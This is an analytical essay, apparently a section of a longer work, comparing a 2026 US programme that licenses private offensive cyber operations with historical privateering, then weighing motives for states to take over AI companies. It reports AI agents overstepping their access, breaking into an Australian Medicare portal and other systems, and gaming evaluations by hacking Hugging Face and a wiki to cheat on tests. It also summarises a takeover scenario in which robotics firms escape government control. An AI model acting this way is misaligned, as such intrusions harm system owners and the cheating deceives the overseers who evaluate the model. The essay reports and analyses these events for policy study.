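The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the programme under the National Coordination Center, part of a task force that an executive order on immigration created in January 2025. Two directors run it, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

Only private American companies can join. Each must be vetted for its technical skill, past operations, premises and staff, and then sign a contract with one of the two departments. The directors must write entry rules that allow small specialist firms to qualify as well as large ones, and must review each company at least once a year.

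The companies can carry out two kinds of operation. In a "cyber surveillance operation", a company collects information by secretly entering a computer system without the owner's permission. In a "cyber effects operation", it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or the data on them.

A company can propose an operation using information from other businesses, such as a bank that has lost money to fraud, or from federal, state and local agencies. Other parts of the government, including the State Department and the intelligence agencies, then check for conflicts with their own work. The directors review every proposal, and the company must wait for their written approval. The directors cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. If a company finds that it has hit an American or a computer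 in the United States by mistake, it must stop and report this immediately.

The departments may also require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. Some press accounts describe the bond as compulsory, but the memorandum leaves the decision to the departments.

Breaking into computers is normally a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the federal criminal code. The act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. According to *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026), the programme seems to rely on this exemption, which is why every operation has to count as the government's own. No court has decided whether the exemption covers a private company working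 for an agency.

The directors had until 11 October to write operating procedures. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still preparing the program and had not decided how to pay or protect companies.

### Targets with links to foreign states

Companies may act only against foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans or American interests. The memorandum excludes groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

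This exclusion covers only government bodies and groups under a government's complete direction. A gang that a foreign government pays, protects or partly directs is still a permitted target, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, overstates the exclusion by describing it as a ban on operations against "state-associated groups".

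Many groups fall between these categories. CSIS describes extensive overlap between Russian criminal groups and state-sponsored hacking. It also describes Chinese state hackers who commit crimes on the side for their own profit. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia are thought to have at least the tacit approval of some Cambodian and Thai leaders. Working out how closely a group is tied to a state could take months.

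Assuming that a group is private makes plausible deniability a disadvantage for any government that secretly uses the group. A government that has always denied any connection to a gang will find it awkward to complain when an American company disables the gang's servers. Cooper and Chertoff think the assumption may even show that disrupting such proxies is a priority.

### Compared with a privateer's commission

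On 15 July, a month before the memorandum, Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, which would revive letters of marque openly. The bill would let the president commission private persons and companies to attack foreign hackers and seize their assets.

| Feature | American privateer, 1776–1815 | Company under the memorandum | Holder of a letter under Lee's bill |
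|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A commission that covered many captures | A contract, and written approval for each operation | A letter from the president, using a power of Congress |
| Bond | Required, usually $5,000 to $10,000 by 1812 | At least $1 million, if the department demands one | Required, in an amount the president chooses |
| Targets | Enemy ships, within written instructions | Foreign cybercriminals, except government bodies and groups a government wholly directs | Foreign attackers and their sponsors, named on a public list |
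| Reward | A share of what the prize court condemned | Not settled, with no provision for prize money | Bounties and, according to Lee, a share of the profits |
| Liability | Loss of the bond, and damages to anyone wronged | No stated protection from lawsuits or foreign prosecution | No lawsuits over acts the letter expressly authorises |

The main difference between a privateer and a company in the programme is who chooses the target. A privateer's captain decided at sea which ships to chase, whereas a company can suggest a target but two officials decide. By Thomson's test of who decides on the use of force, the companies are closer to the private liners that the American navy used in 1898 than to privateers.

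However, those liners had naval captains on board. Devin Lynch, a former official in the Office of the National Cyber Director, argues in an essay for Aspen Digital that approving an operation does not amount to supervising it. The company has to judge for itself whether its operation is about to kill someone, and if something goes wrong, it has to notice the mistake, stop and report what it did.

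Lynch argues that the bond proves the companies are privateers, because governments command their agents but demand bonds from people they license. An ordinary contractor's bond guarantees that the government gets what it paid for, whereas this one punishes misconduct. The bond does resemble a privateer's, but that is weak evidence, because the departments could run the programme without requiring bonds. It does suggest that the government expects to have less control over these companies than over its own staff.

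Neither the memorandum nor Lee's bill creates anything like a prize court where foreign owners could seek redress if a company attacked their computers by mistake. The memorandum also states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce against the United States. An eighteenth-century neutral merchant had a clearer remedy for a wrongful seizure than a foreign business would have today for a mistaken attack.

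### Pay and legal risk

The memorandum offers no prize money and does not specify what happens to seized assets. Cooper and Chertoff expect the government to address pay in later contracts, since federal law generally forbids agencies to accept unpaid services. Until then, companies do not know what they would earn for taking on considerable legal risk.

Unlike a privateer's commission, the memorandum gives no protection abroad, and a foreign country could prosecute an American company's employees under its own hacking laws. It also does not address state computer-crime laws, lawsuits by third parties or insurance. Cooper and Chertoff note that, after a recent Supreme Court decision, contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct it did not specifically order or authorise. They warn that companies using AI agents face a particular risk, because an agent that goes beyond its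 instructions would be acting outside government supervision.

Thomson found the same conflict between control and profit in the regulation of privateers. In *Missed the Marque*, Hardy (2026) predicts that the programme will not attract the talent it needs, partly because it offers no apparent financial incentive.

Lee's bill tries to solve this problem with money. In *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026), Lee describes the plan as stealing from America's enemies and "splitting the profits with the federal government". The president could take up to 15 percent of the assets each holder recovered to pay for bounties, a much smaller share than the 30 to 40 percent the government took from privateers in the War of 1812.

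The bill is unclear about the remaining $8.5 million. Lee's statement implies that the company would keep it. But under another clause of the bill, any recovered funds that the government does not spend on bounties or rewards go to a federal fund for crime victims. The bill lists returning stolen money to Americans as one of its purposes but contains no procedure for deciding whose money a company has seized.

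Lee's bill would also permit more dangerous operations. It does not exclude foreign governments as targets, and it covers anyone the president names as a sponsor of cyberattacks. If Congress ever authorised traditional letters of marque, the president could let the same companies operate on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Holders would have to keep a log for five years, but the bill does not require anyone to approve each operation.

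### The case for using companies

Supporters argue that the government has too few people for the work. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), reports that American consumers lost more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. In *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, Uren (2026) explains that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups. The National Security Agency concentrates on foreign intelligence and the military's Cyber Command on warfare, which leaves hundreds of criminal groups that nobody is trying to disrupt.

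Companies also have information that the government lacks, because they run much of the infrastructure that criminals use. In CyberScoop's *A bold new strategy or a dangerous precedent?*, Joshua Steinman, a former White House cybersecurity official, says that Russia and China already use private hackers on a large scale. In his view the programme is a step towards parity, and government staff would still handle the most sensitive operations.

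Lynch accepts that the government needs more capacity but wants it to build its own. He points to international operations against the criminal groups Emotet, Hive and LockBit, in which governments used warrants, allies and private expertise without letting companies carry out the attacks. These cases show that governments can disrupt major groups this way, but they do not resolve Uren's concern about the hundreds of smaller ones.

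### Mistakes, retaliation and oversight

Critics worry most about companies attacking the wrong target. Michael Garcia, a former federal cybersecurity official, told CyberScoop that pressure to identify attackers quickly could lead a company to hack a foreign government by accident. Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant, thinks companies have an incentive to know as little as possible about a target, because learning that it belongs to a state would end the operation. The assumption that targeted groups are private makes this worse. Jason Kikta, quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, calls it "farcical" to think that companies can identify attackers better than the National Security Agency.

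Criminals as well as governments could retaliate. CSIS notes that companies fear for their staff's safety, particularly if the government asks them to act against drug cartels. The law firm Steptoe warns that badly judged operations could escalate attacks by hostile states that work with criminals.

Uren thinks these fears are exaggerated, because even WannaCry and NotPetya, the most damaging cyberattacks so far, caused no significant problems for the governments behind them. This is some reassurance for Washington, but less for a company, because its employees may travel to countries that want to arrest them. If governments rarely face serious consequences for hacking, accountability gives them little reason to control the companies they use.

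Even Uren wants more oversight. The programme's directors must report on it once a year, but only to two White House officials. Garcia would have liked courts to review operations, as they have done when companies took down criminal networks.

Both sides also appeal to the history of privateering. In The Straits Times' *US takes risky bet on private ‘pirates’ to combat cybercrime* (2026), Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, told AFP that privateering failed because nobody could watch a ship after it left port, whereas officials can now follow an operation throughout. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward replied that privateering "became more trouble than it was worth". Neither account fits the 1856 ban well, because Britain was mainly concerned about other countries' privateers rather than its own.

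### What each explanation predicts

The capacity explanation predicts that a government will turn to companies for work it cannot do itself, and the programme's supporters give this reason. Some rulers licensed privateers because they could not afford a navy. The United States can raise far more money than they could, but it is short of skilled people and of time to pursue minor criminals. Capacity does not explain why two officials must review every operation, since the reviews use more of the government's scarce time.

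The accountability explanation predicts tight approval and care to avoid targets tied to foreign states. The programme has tight approval, but domestic law may be the reason. The exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers the work of government agencies, so the government would have had to supervise the companies even if it did not care about foreign complaints.

The ban on operations that amount to a use of force is better evidence, because the exception does not require it. Cooper and Chertoff think the ban is probably meant to avoid escalation with foreign adversaries. However, they note that the memorandum does not rule out approval by someone more senior than the directors, so the government may just be reserving such decisions for higher officials.

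The rule on targets only partly fits the accountability explanation. It keeps companies away from foreign ministries and military units, where an attack would be most likely to cause a crisis. But it lets them attack a group unless there is evidence that the group belongs to a state. A government whose main aim was to avoid disputes would require evidence that the group was private before allowing an attack.

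By making the companies its agents, the government also gives up the excuse that James I's advisers recommended for the Virginia Company, because it cannot easily call an operation private after its own officials have approved it in writing. Secrecy may partly replace that excuse, since companies are supposed to carry out surveillance undetected, and a foreign government cannot protest an intrusion it never discovers.

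Disapproval of private force seems to have had little lasting effect. In March 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", according to CyberScoop. Five months later the president signed a memorandum authorising companies to carry out offensive operations. The memorandum avoids the term "letters of marque", which Lee uses proudly.

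### What later conduct could show

One programme cannot show which explanation is right. Officials could have had several reasons for most of its rules, and part of the design is in a classified annex. The rules also show only what the government intended before anything went wrong.

Washington's response to a serious mistake would be more informative. Suppose a company disables a foreign ministry's computer and that country's government protests. If Washington paid compensation and narrowed the list of permitted targets while its own agencies were still short of staff, accountability would be the better explanation. If it ignored the protest and kept approving similar operations, foreign complaints would seem to matter little.

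The capacity explanation would gain support if the government ended the programme after hiring enough hackers of its own, without foreign pressure, or if officials began approving operations in batches because they could not keep up. Robert Graham, who runs a security company, suggested to CyberScoop that law enforcement might eventually tell companies to stop asking for approval and use their own judgement. The memorandum already requires the centre to automate parts of the process where it can.

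A decision to pay companies from seized assets would be harder to interpret. It would show that the government needed to attract more companies, but if it still reviewed every target, it might be as worried about foreign complaints as before.

Outsiders may see little of this. The first status report is due on 8 February 2027, and the memorandum does not require the government to publish it.

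## Which motive would lead a state to take over AI capabilities

Saying that a state might "reclaim" AI capabilities suggests that it once held them and lent them out. Governments did this with privateers, who needed a commission to operate. AI companies hold no such commission. They built general-purpose systems, mostly with private money, and sell them for office work, programming and research, so a government that wanted their capabilities would have to take something it had never granted.

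The state helped create the technology. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that public money paid for much of the research behind the internet, GPS and deep learning, while private firms captured almost all the commercial gains. This may give taxpayers a claim to some of the profits. But a research grant does not permit anyone to use force, and a government cannot withdraw it once researchers have published the results.

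### Where the comparison with privateers works

The comparison works best for cyberattacks, weapons and intelligence, because states have long claimed the right to decide who may use such capabilities abroad. A company that breaks into a foreign computer normally commits a crime, but under the August hacking memorandum it could be doing government work. Permission matters in the same way for software that guides armed drones or searches intercepted messages. Nobody needs a state's permission to tutor a child or draft a letter, so the comparison doesn't apply to most of what AI systems do.

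The comparison with privateering has limits even for attack and espionage. A shipowner who gave up his commission could remove the extra guns and go back to carrying sugar. AI developers cannot separate peaceful and hostile uses so easily, because a model that finds software flaws for people who want to fix them can also find them for an attacker. A government that took over every system capable of cyberattack would also take over much of the ordinary software business.

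AI models are also easy to copy. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. The East India Company lost its army when the Crown took it over, but if a government took a copy of a model's weights, the developer could keep using the original.

The companies also have a control problem that privateers' owners did not have. A privateer captain seized neutral ships because he wanted the money. In 2026, much of the trouble came from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions) doing things their developers had not intended. A state that took over a company would inherit this problem.

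AI is also often compared to nuclear weapons, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that this comparison is misdirecting AI policy. It is a poor guide to takeovers because the American government itself ran the project that built the first atomic bombs and had no private bomb-maker to take over.

### Stanger and the "AI Raj"

In September 2026 the political scientist Allison Stanger compared AI laboratories with the East India Company. Stanger (2026) wrote in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that the company collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions before the Crown stepped in. Stanger argues that an "AI Raj" of private firms is now taking on public functions in the same way, and colonising humanity's accumulated knowledge instead of territory.

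Stanger's argument is mainly about who makes the rules. The same company trains a model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and decides who can use it. Users cannot move their history with one company's system to a competitor. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declined to release its most capable model to the public and offered it to about fifty vetted partners instead. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one firm made such an important decision without any public deliberation.

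The comparison is persuasive on that point, since the East India Company also made decisions for people who had no say in them. It is weaker on force, because a farmer in Bengal could not refuse to pay the company's taxes, whereas someone who dislikes one AI system can switch to another, although they leave their accumulated history behind. Stanger notes that new laptops will be able to run large models locally, which should make leaving easier, but the manufacturer may still control what the software is allowed to do.

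Parliament could also impose new terms on the East India Company whenever the company's charter came up for renewal. AI companies have no charter that expires, so a legislature that wants to change the terms on which they operate has to pass a new law. If the bill fails, the companies can continue as before.

Stanger does not want the government to take over the laboratories. She objects to an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme giving the government up to thirty days' early access to the most capable models. Officials choose the models through a classified process, and she compares this secrecy with China's system of state review. She would rather have public libraries and other civic bodies run their own AI systems, at a cost of $50 to $75 billion over five years for the full network.

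Others use the same history to argue for tougher laws. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* (2026) reports a historian's view that Congress could learn from how Britain dealt with the East India Company. If Congress follows that example, it should expect a slow process, since ninety-two years passed between the first Commons inquiry and the Crown's takeover.

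### When foreign complaints could lead to a takeover

For accountability to be the motive, an AI system would first have to do serious harm in another country, and investigators would have to trace the harm to a particular company. The victim's government would then have to blame the company's home state as well as the company. Finally, the home state would have to find that regulation could not reduce its liability to an acceptable level.

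During an internal OpenAI test on 18 June 2026, an AI agent told to find figures on Australian spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It gained enough access to write files to the portal's server. According to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, OpenAI says it discovered the break-in only on 11 August, and it told the Australian government thirty days later.

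The harm crossed a border but was not severe. Compton (2026), in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, reported that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Other incidents that year were similar. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Agents also hijacked a German wiki site to share test answers. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies.

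Tracing the attacks was possible but slow. An agent leaves only technical traces and has nothing like the flag and commission that identified who was responsible for a privateer. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which OpenAI had not noticed.

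The argument fails at the next step because the public complaints were about OpenAI, not the United States. The Irish Times' *OpenAI ‘agent’ hacked Australian public health service website* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in New York and called the delay "unacceptable". Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that experts also wanted action against the company.

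One reason may be that Australia could put pressure on the company directly. Denmark had to seek compensation from France for Thurot's raid in 1758, because the captain had no business in Denmark that it could threaten. A modern AI company has customers around the world that it wants to keep. A closer precedent is the Mughal emperor's seizure of the East India Company's property in India, which he carried out instead of appealing to London. If foreign governments can punish an AI company themselves, they have less reason to press its home state, which then has less reason to take the company over.

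The limited harm and Australia's alliance with the United States may also explain the restraint. A hostile government whose power grid had failed might well blame Washington. The Australian case shows only that a traceable intrusion into a foreign government's computers is not enough to bring such blame.

The United States has also not yet tried most of the regulation that would have to fail before it took over AI capabilities. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to report only the most serious incidents, such as those that kill or injure more than fifty people or cause $1 billion in damage. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) finds no clear legal answer to its question. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted a way to hold AI companies accountable but said his company would not sue at that time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When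 Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct. These would be the modern equivalent of the security Britain demanded from privateers in 1758. If they worked as well, the need for accountability would give the government no reason to take over AI capabilities.

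### What a state must answer for

State responsibility is the body of international law on when an act counts as a state's own, which lawyers call attribution, and when a state must answer for failing to prevent harm. Whether a state must answer for such a failure usually depends on whether it exercised due diligence, the reasonable care it must take to stop people on its territory from harming other states.

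The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, set out the rules on attribution in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, including its army and ministries. It is also responsible for the acts of a company to which its law has given governmental powers, even if the company exceeds them. The same applies to private persons who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and to private acts that the state later adopts as its own.

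Paying or supplying a private group does not by itself make a state responsible for what the group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that the rebels' abuses did not count as American acts because the United States had not had effective control of the operations in which they took place. By this standard the Medicare intrusion was not an American act either, because no official ordered or directed it. A company that carried out an approved operation under the hacking memorandum would be in a very different position, because it would be following the government's instructions.

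A state can still be liable for its own failure to prevent private harm. The 1871 treaty that sent the *Alabama* dispute to arbitration required neutral governments to use due diligence to stop people from fitting out warships on their territory. The arbitrators decided that the care required of a neutral government should be proportional to the risk that its failure would pose to the countries at war. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged two British warships, because Albania had given no warning even though it must have known the mines were in its waters.

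States disagree about how far this duty applies to computers. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, but described this as a voluntary norm. Britain, which had to pay for the *Alabama*, has since said that there is not enough state practice to establish a specific binding rule for cyberspace.

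What the government knows matters under either view. In June 2026 the American government could say that it did not know OpenAI's agent was in an Australian server, since OpenAI did not know either. By October officials knew that several companies' agents had broken into other people's systems, and that OpenAI had admitted another intrusion on 20 September, weeks after announcing new safeguards. It would therefore be harder for the government to claim ignorance about a similar attack in 2027. Jefferson made much the same distinction in 1793 when he decided which captured ships to pay for.

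Washington's response could also count against it. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment to internal controls and outside audits. Görgen points out that each company's own board receives the audit reports and that no public authority can impose penalties. After a serious attack, a foreign government could argue that the United States had known about the danger and left the companies to deal with it.

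Even then, the law would not require a takeover. Due diligence requires reasonable measures, which could include inspections, reporting rules and the power to shut a system down. A takeover could increase the state's liability. If a government department ran the agents, their acts would count as the state's own, and the government could no longer argue that it had taken reasonable care in overseeing a private company. A state that mainly wanted to avoid liability would therefore restrict or ban the dangerous activity first. It would have reason to take control only if it thought it could prevent many more incidents than a regulator could.

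### A robotics company attacks another country

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a much more serious case, in which robotics companies fight their own governments. It is one of several scenarios in the paper in which AI leads to the death of nearly all humans. Critch, a computer scientist, and Tsimerman, a mathematician, present these scenarios as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts.

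By 2029 in this scenario, private fleets of robots can mine materials and manufacture more robots without outside help. The companies ask permission to defend their home countries against authoritarian states, but legislatures split along party lines and decide nothing. Many employees become more loyal to their company than to their country. Authoritarian governments have meanwhile taken over their own robotics industries.

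Foreign spy drones then approach one company's facilities. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone bases in the country that sent them. The company's own government sends law enforcement officers to bring it under control. The executives respond with a secret cyberattack on that government, partly to make it more willing to fight the foreign country. The government discovers who was responsible and uses military force against the company. Robotics companies elsewhere become alarmed, fighting spreads, and one of the companies eventually releases lethal pathogens.

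The counterattack would probably not be attributable to the home state, which neither ordered it nor approved of it afterwards. If the legislature had given the companies the defensive powers they wanted, the state would have to answer for the attack even though the company had exceeded those powers. A licence would therefore create liability, as it did for governments that commissioned privateers.

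The home state would still have a due diligence problem. It knew that the company had a private force capable of attacking another country, and a deadlocked legislature is not an excuse in international law.

In the scenario, the company causes three of the kinds of trouble that licensed violence caused rulers: it escapes its government's control, risks drawing the country into a war and then attacks its own side. The home government uses military force mainly because the company has attacked it. Accountability is not the main motive, since the foreign government never demands an answer and the home government acts before anyone asks it to.

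The motive is therefore closer to fear of private power. Thomson found this fear surprisingly weak among governments that dealt with the chartered companies. But a robot fleet at home would be a much more immediate threat than an army in Bengal, which may be why the authoritarian governments in the scenario act early.

Critch and Tsimerman's scenario also suggests that delay makes a takeover more dangerous. Britain took control of the East India Company's policy while the company still depended on Parliament, but the companies in the scenario need nothing from their governments by the time the governments act. The scenario depends on that independence, since a company that still had to buy chips, electricity and spare parts would be far easier to stop.

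### A supplier that refuses

In early 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested a different motive: the government wanted a capability that its supplier would not provide on the government's terms. Anthropic did not want the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Defence officials replied that they had no interest in either. But they said they needed to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier could not set policy for the armed forces.

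Officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. They also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not in good conscience agree. He pointed out that officials were threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and also to treat its model as essential to it.

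The government chose to exclude Anthropic. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, records that the government relied on two laws, one for defence supply chains and one for federal information technology. Goble, in *When AI Collided With the Chain of Command*, notes that officials had never before publicly applied the defence law to an American company with a valid federal contract. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

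In late August a federal judge, Rita Lin, voided the blacklisting. She called the government's justification "slim" and found that the government had retreated from the main part of its own risk assessment. Its entire reasoning was in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after two of the three actions the memorandum was meant to support. A second designation was still before the federal appeals court in Washington when she ruled.

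The dispute is good evidence that a supplier's refusal can provoke a government, but poor evidence that it leads to a takeover, because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening that the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms. Goble says the agreement contained safeguards identical to Anthropic's, which OpenAI built into the contract, the technical design and oversight by cleared staff. If that is right, Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing less about what the military could do than about who had the authority to decide, which is the first of Thomson's questions about any armed force.

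A government would have more reason to take over a model if every capable supplier refused, or if one company was far ahead of the others. Even then, it could negotiate for a special version. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude cover its general models and that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit them. The article treats this exception as a serious gap in the company's safeguards, but the exception also means that a supplier may be willing to adapt its product for a government without being forced to.

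Grogan thinks governments will prefer open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A government that holds the weights can run the model on its own computers, and the developer cannot withdraw it or change the terms. This would solve the Pentagon's problem without taking anything from Anthropic. However, Grogan overstates how easily open models can replace the best closed ones, which are still some months ahead. Grogan also says that most of the leading open reasoning models come from China, so the Pentagon would have to worry about how their developers trained them.

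The government also placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which it lifted by the beginning of July. Kahn (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos are back* that the government still had no transparent rules for future releases. Both the blacklisting and the export controls limited what Anthropic could sell and to whom, but left the company in charge of its models.

### What a takeover would cost

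The fiscal explanation for the end of privateering predicts that a state will replace private force once it can afford its own. AI companies are spending on a scale that few governments could match. Stanger estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend $700 billion on new infrastructure in 2026, and reports that one AI laboratory has promised to buy $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on defence.

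The companies' longer-term commitments are larger still. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports Bloomberg's total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes leases of up to thirty years and some spending unrelated to AI, so it isn't directly comparable with an annual budget. But it does suggest that the companies are better able to pay for AI than Elizabethan investors were to pay for the navy.

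A large state could easily afford to train its own model. Grogan puts the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at $60 million to $100 million, and that of GPT-4.5 two years later at about $500 million. Keeping up with the leading companies would be much harder, because the state would also need data centres, experienced researchers and a new model every few months.

Buying one of those companies would cost more than building a single model. Görgen reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion. The American Constitution requires the federal government to pay just compensation for property it takes, so it could not save money by seizing the company.

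Cost is therefore a reason for governments to keep relying on private companies. It could become a reason for a takeover if a company failed, as the Dutch East India Company did.

Grogan argues that AI companies are vulnerable to this kind of failure because their financing is circular. Cloud companies invest in AI laboratories, which spend much of the money on computing from the same cloud companies. Amazon, for example, invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which uses Amazon as its main cloud and training provider. The spending helps justify a higher valuation in the next investment round. If investors lost confidence, a government that depended on a laboratory for defence or public services might have to rescue it.

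The financial failure that would make this motive important had not happened, and there was little sign of it in 2026. Grogan wrote in March that the financing was collapsing, but Anthropic was then valued at $380 billion, and by September it was seeking a valuation more than five times as high. A high valuation does not rule out bankruptcy.

### Building military capacity

Professional navies allowed governments to do without privateers. The Pentagon may be building a similar capacity for autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a 30 November memo on a new command that would bring together the military's separate drone efforts. The target is for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

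The command would give officers more control over how the armed forces use drones, but it does not show that the Pentagon wants to take drones or AI models away from private companies. It would reorganise work that the military already does, and no private company would lose the right to use force, because none had it. Private firms could keep supplying the equipment, as private shipyards did when they built many of the warships that replaced privateers.

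The private liners that the American navy commanded in 1898 may be a better precedent for AI than a state-owned fleet. A military with enough trained staff could run a private company's models on its own computers and decide every target itself, without owning the company.

Experienced staff could make a takeover more practical, because a government would gain little from seizing a laboratory without people who understood its systems. But military capacity also reduces the need for a takeover. If officers can already decide how to use a model, taking over its developer would mainly add research and production. A military would want these if it feared that its supplier might fail, refuse or sell to an enemy. Capacity therefore seems more likely to make a takeover easier for a state with another motive than to cause one alone.

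### Depending on foreign companies

Governments outside the United States and China worry instead about relying on AI systems that foreign companies own and foreign governments could restrict. Many have started sovereign AI programmes to try to gain control over the models, data and computing they use.

Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* reports that senior politicians said privately that President Trump's policies had made them realise they no longer controlled their digital infrastructure, financial assets or defence. It suggests that medium-sized countries could form alliances to compete with America and China. The American export controls on Anthropic's models gave such countries a practical reason for concern by showing that Washington was willing to restrict access.

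These governments cannot take over an American laboratory, because it is outside their jurisdiction. They can build a national model, buy computers or take control of data centres on their own territory. But a data centre may be worth less than it seems if only its location is domestic and the chips, software and models all come from abroad. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares sovereign AI with earlier struggles over oil and quotes a historian's remark that the only Iraqi thing about the Iraq Petroleum Company was the location of the oil.

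Iraq nationalised the company in 1972 and gained control of the oil because the company could not move the reserves abroad. A government that seized a data centre would get the buildings and machines, but a foreign developer could stop updating the model or cut off access to it. A copy of the weights would be more valuable than the building, though the copy would become outdated as newer models appeared.

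The companies also sell sovereignty as a product. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* notes that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, sells "sovereign AI" to governments and "self-sovereign AI" to corporations that want to manage government scrutiny. A government that buys this service gains some control over where its data goes but still depends on the supplier.

National control is still the motive with the clearest evidence behind it, because governments are spending money on their own AI capacity. The closest precedent is the surrender of the Hudson's Bay Company's lands, which was prompted by fear of American expansion. However, most of the current government programmes build new capacity and leave existing companies alone, so they are takeovers only in a loose sense.

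Taking over companies at home also does not restrain companies abroad. A government worried about what foreign AI systems could do might prefer an agreement like the one of 1856, in which Britain gave up one of its own rights in order to persuade other countries to abandon privateering.

### Oversight and takeover

A state can gain a great deal of control over a company without owning it, as Britain did with the East India Company from 1784. Most proposals in Washington in 2026 did not go that far.

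Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three bills, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models did to others. It would also let the government limit how quickly capabilities grew, although most of its measures would take effect only after eighteen months.

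A release rule would not have prevented the Medicare intrusion, because the agent was running in an internal test. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed it sooner, and the liability rule would have given OpenAI a reason to look. *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. This would help only after someone had noticed the problem, and in the Australian case OpenAI took fifty-four days to notice.

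Two of Thomson's questions, who decides on the use of a force and who owns it, help to separate these measures from a takeover:

| Measure | Who decides | Who owns the model |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June order | The company | The company |
| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | The company, unless the regulator blocks the model or limits its growth | The company |
| Approval under the MONITOR Act | The government decides on release, and the company on most other things | The company |
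| Government use of open weights | The government, for its own copy | Nobody exclusively, since others can download it |
| Full takeover | The government | The government |

The first three rows describe oversight, even though the MONITOR Act would give officials a veto that could cost a company billions of dollars. A veto lets the government stop a release but does not let it tell the company what to build or whom to attack. The boundary between oversight and takeover would become unclear if officials gave such orders while leaving the company privately owned, as the Board of Control did with the East India Company.

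Oversight may also make a later takeover easier, as it did in India. Evaluators would learn how the companies worked, and the government would employ people who could run a laboratory. But effective oversight would remove some of the reasons for a takeover.

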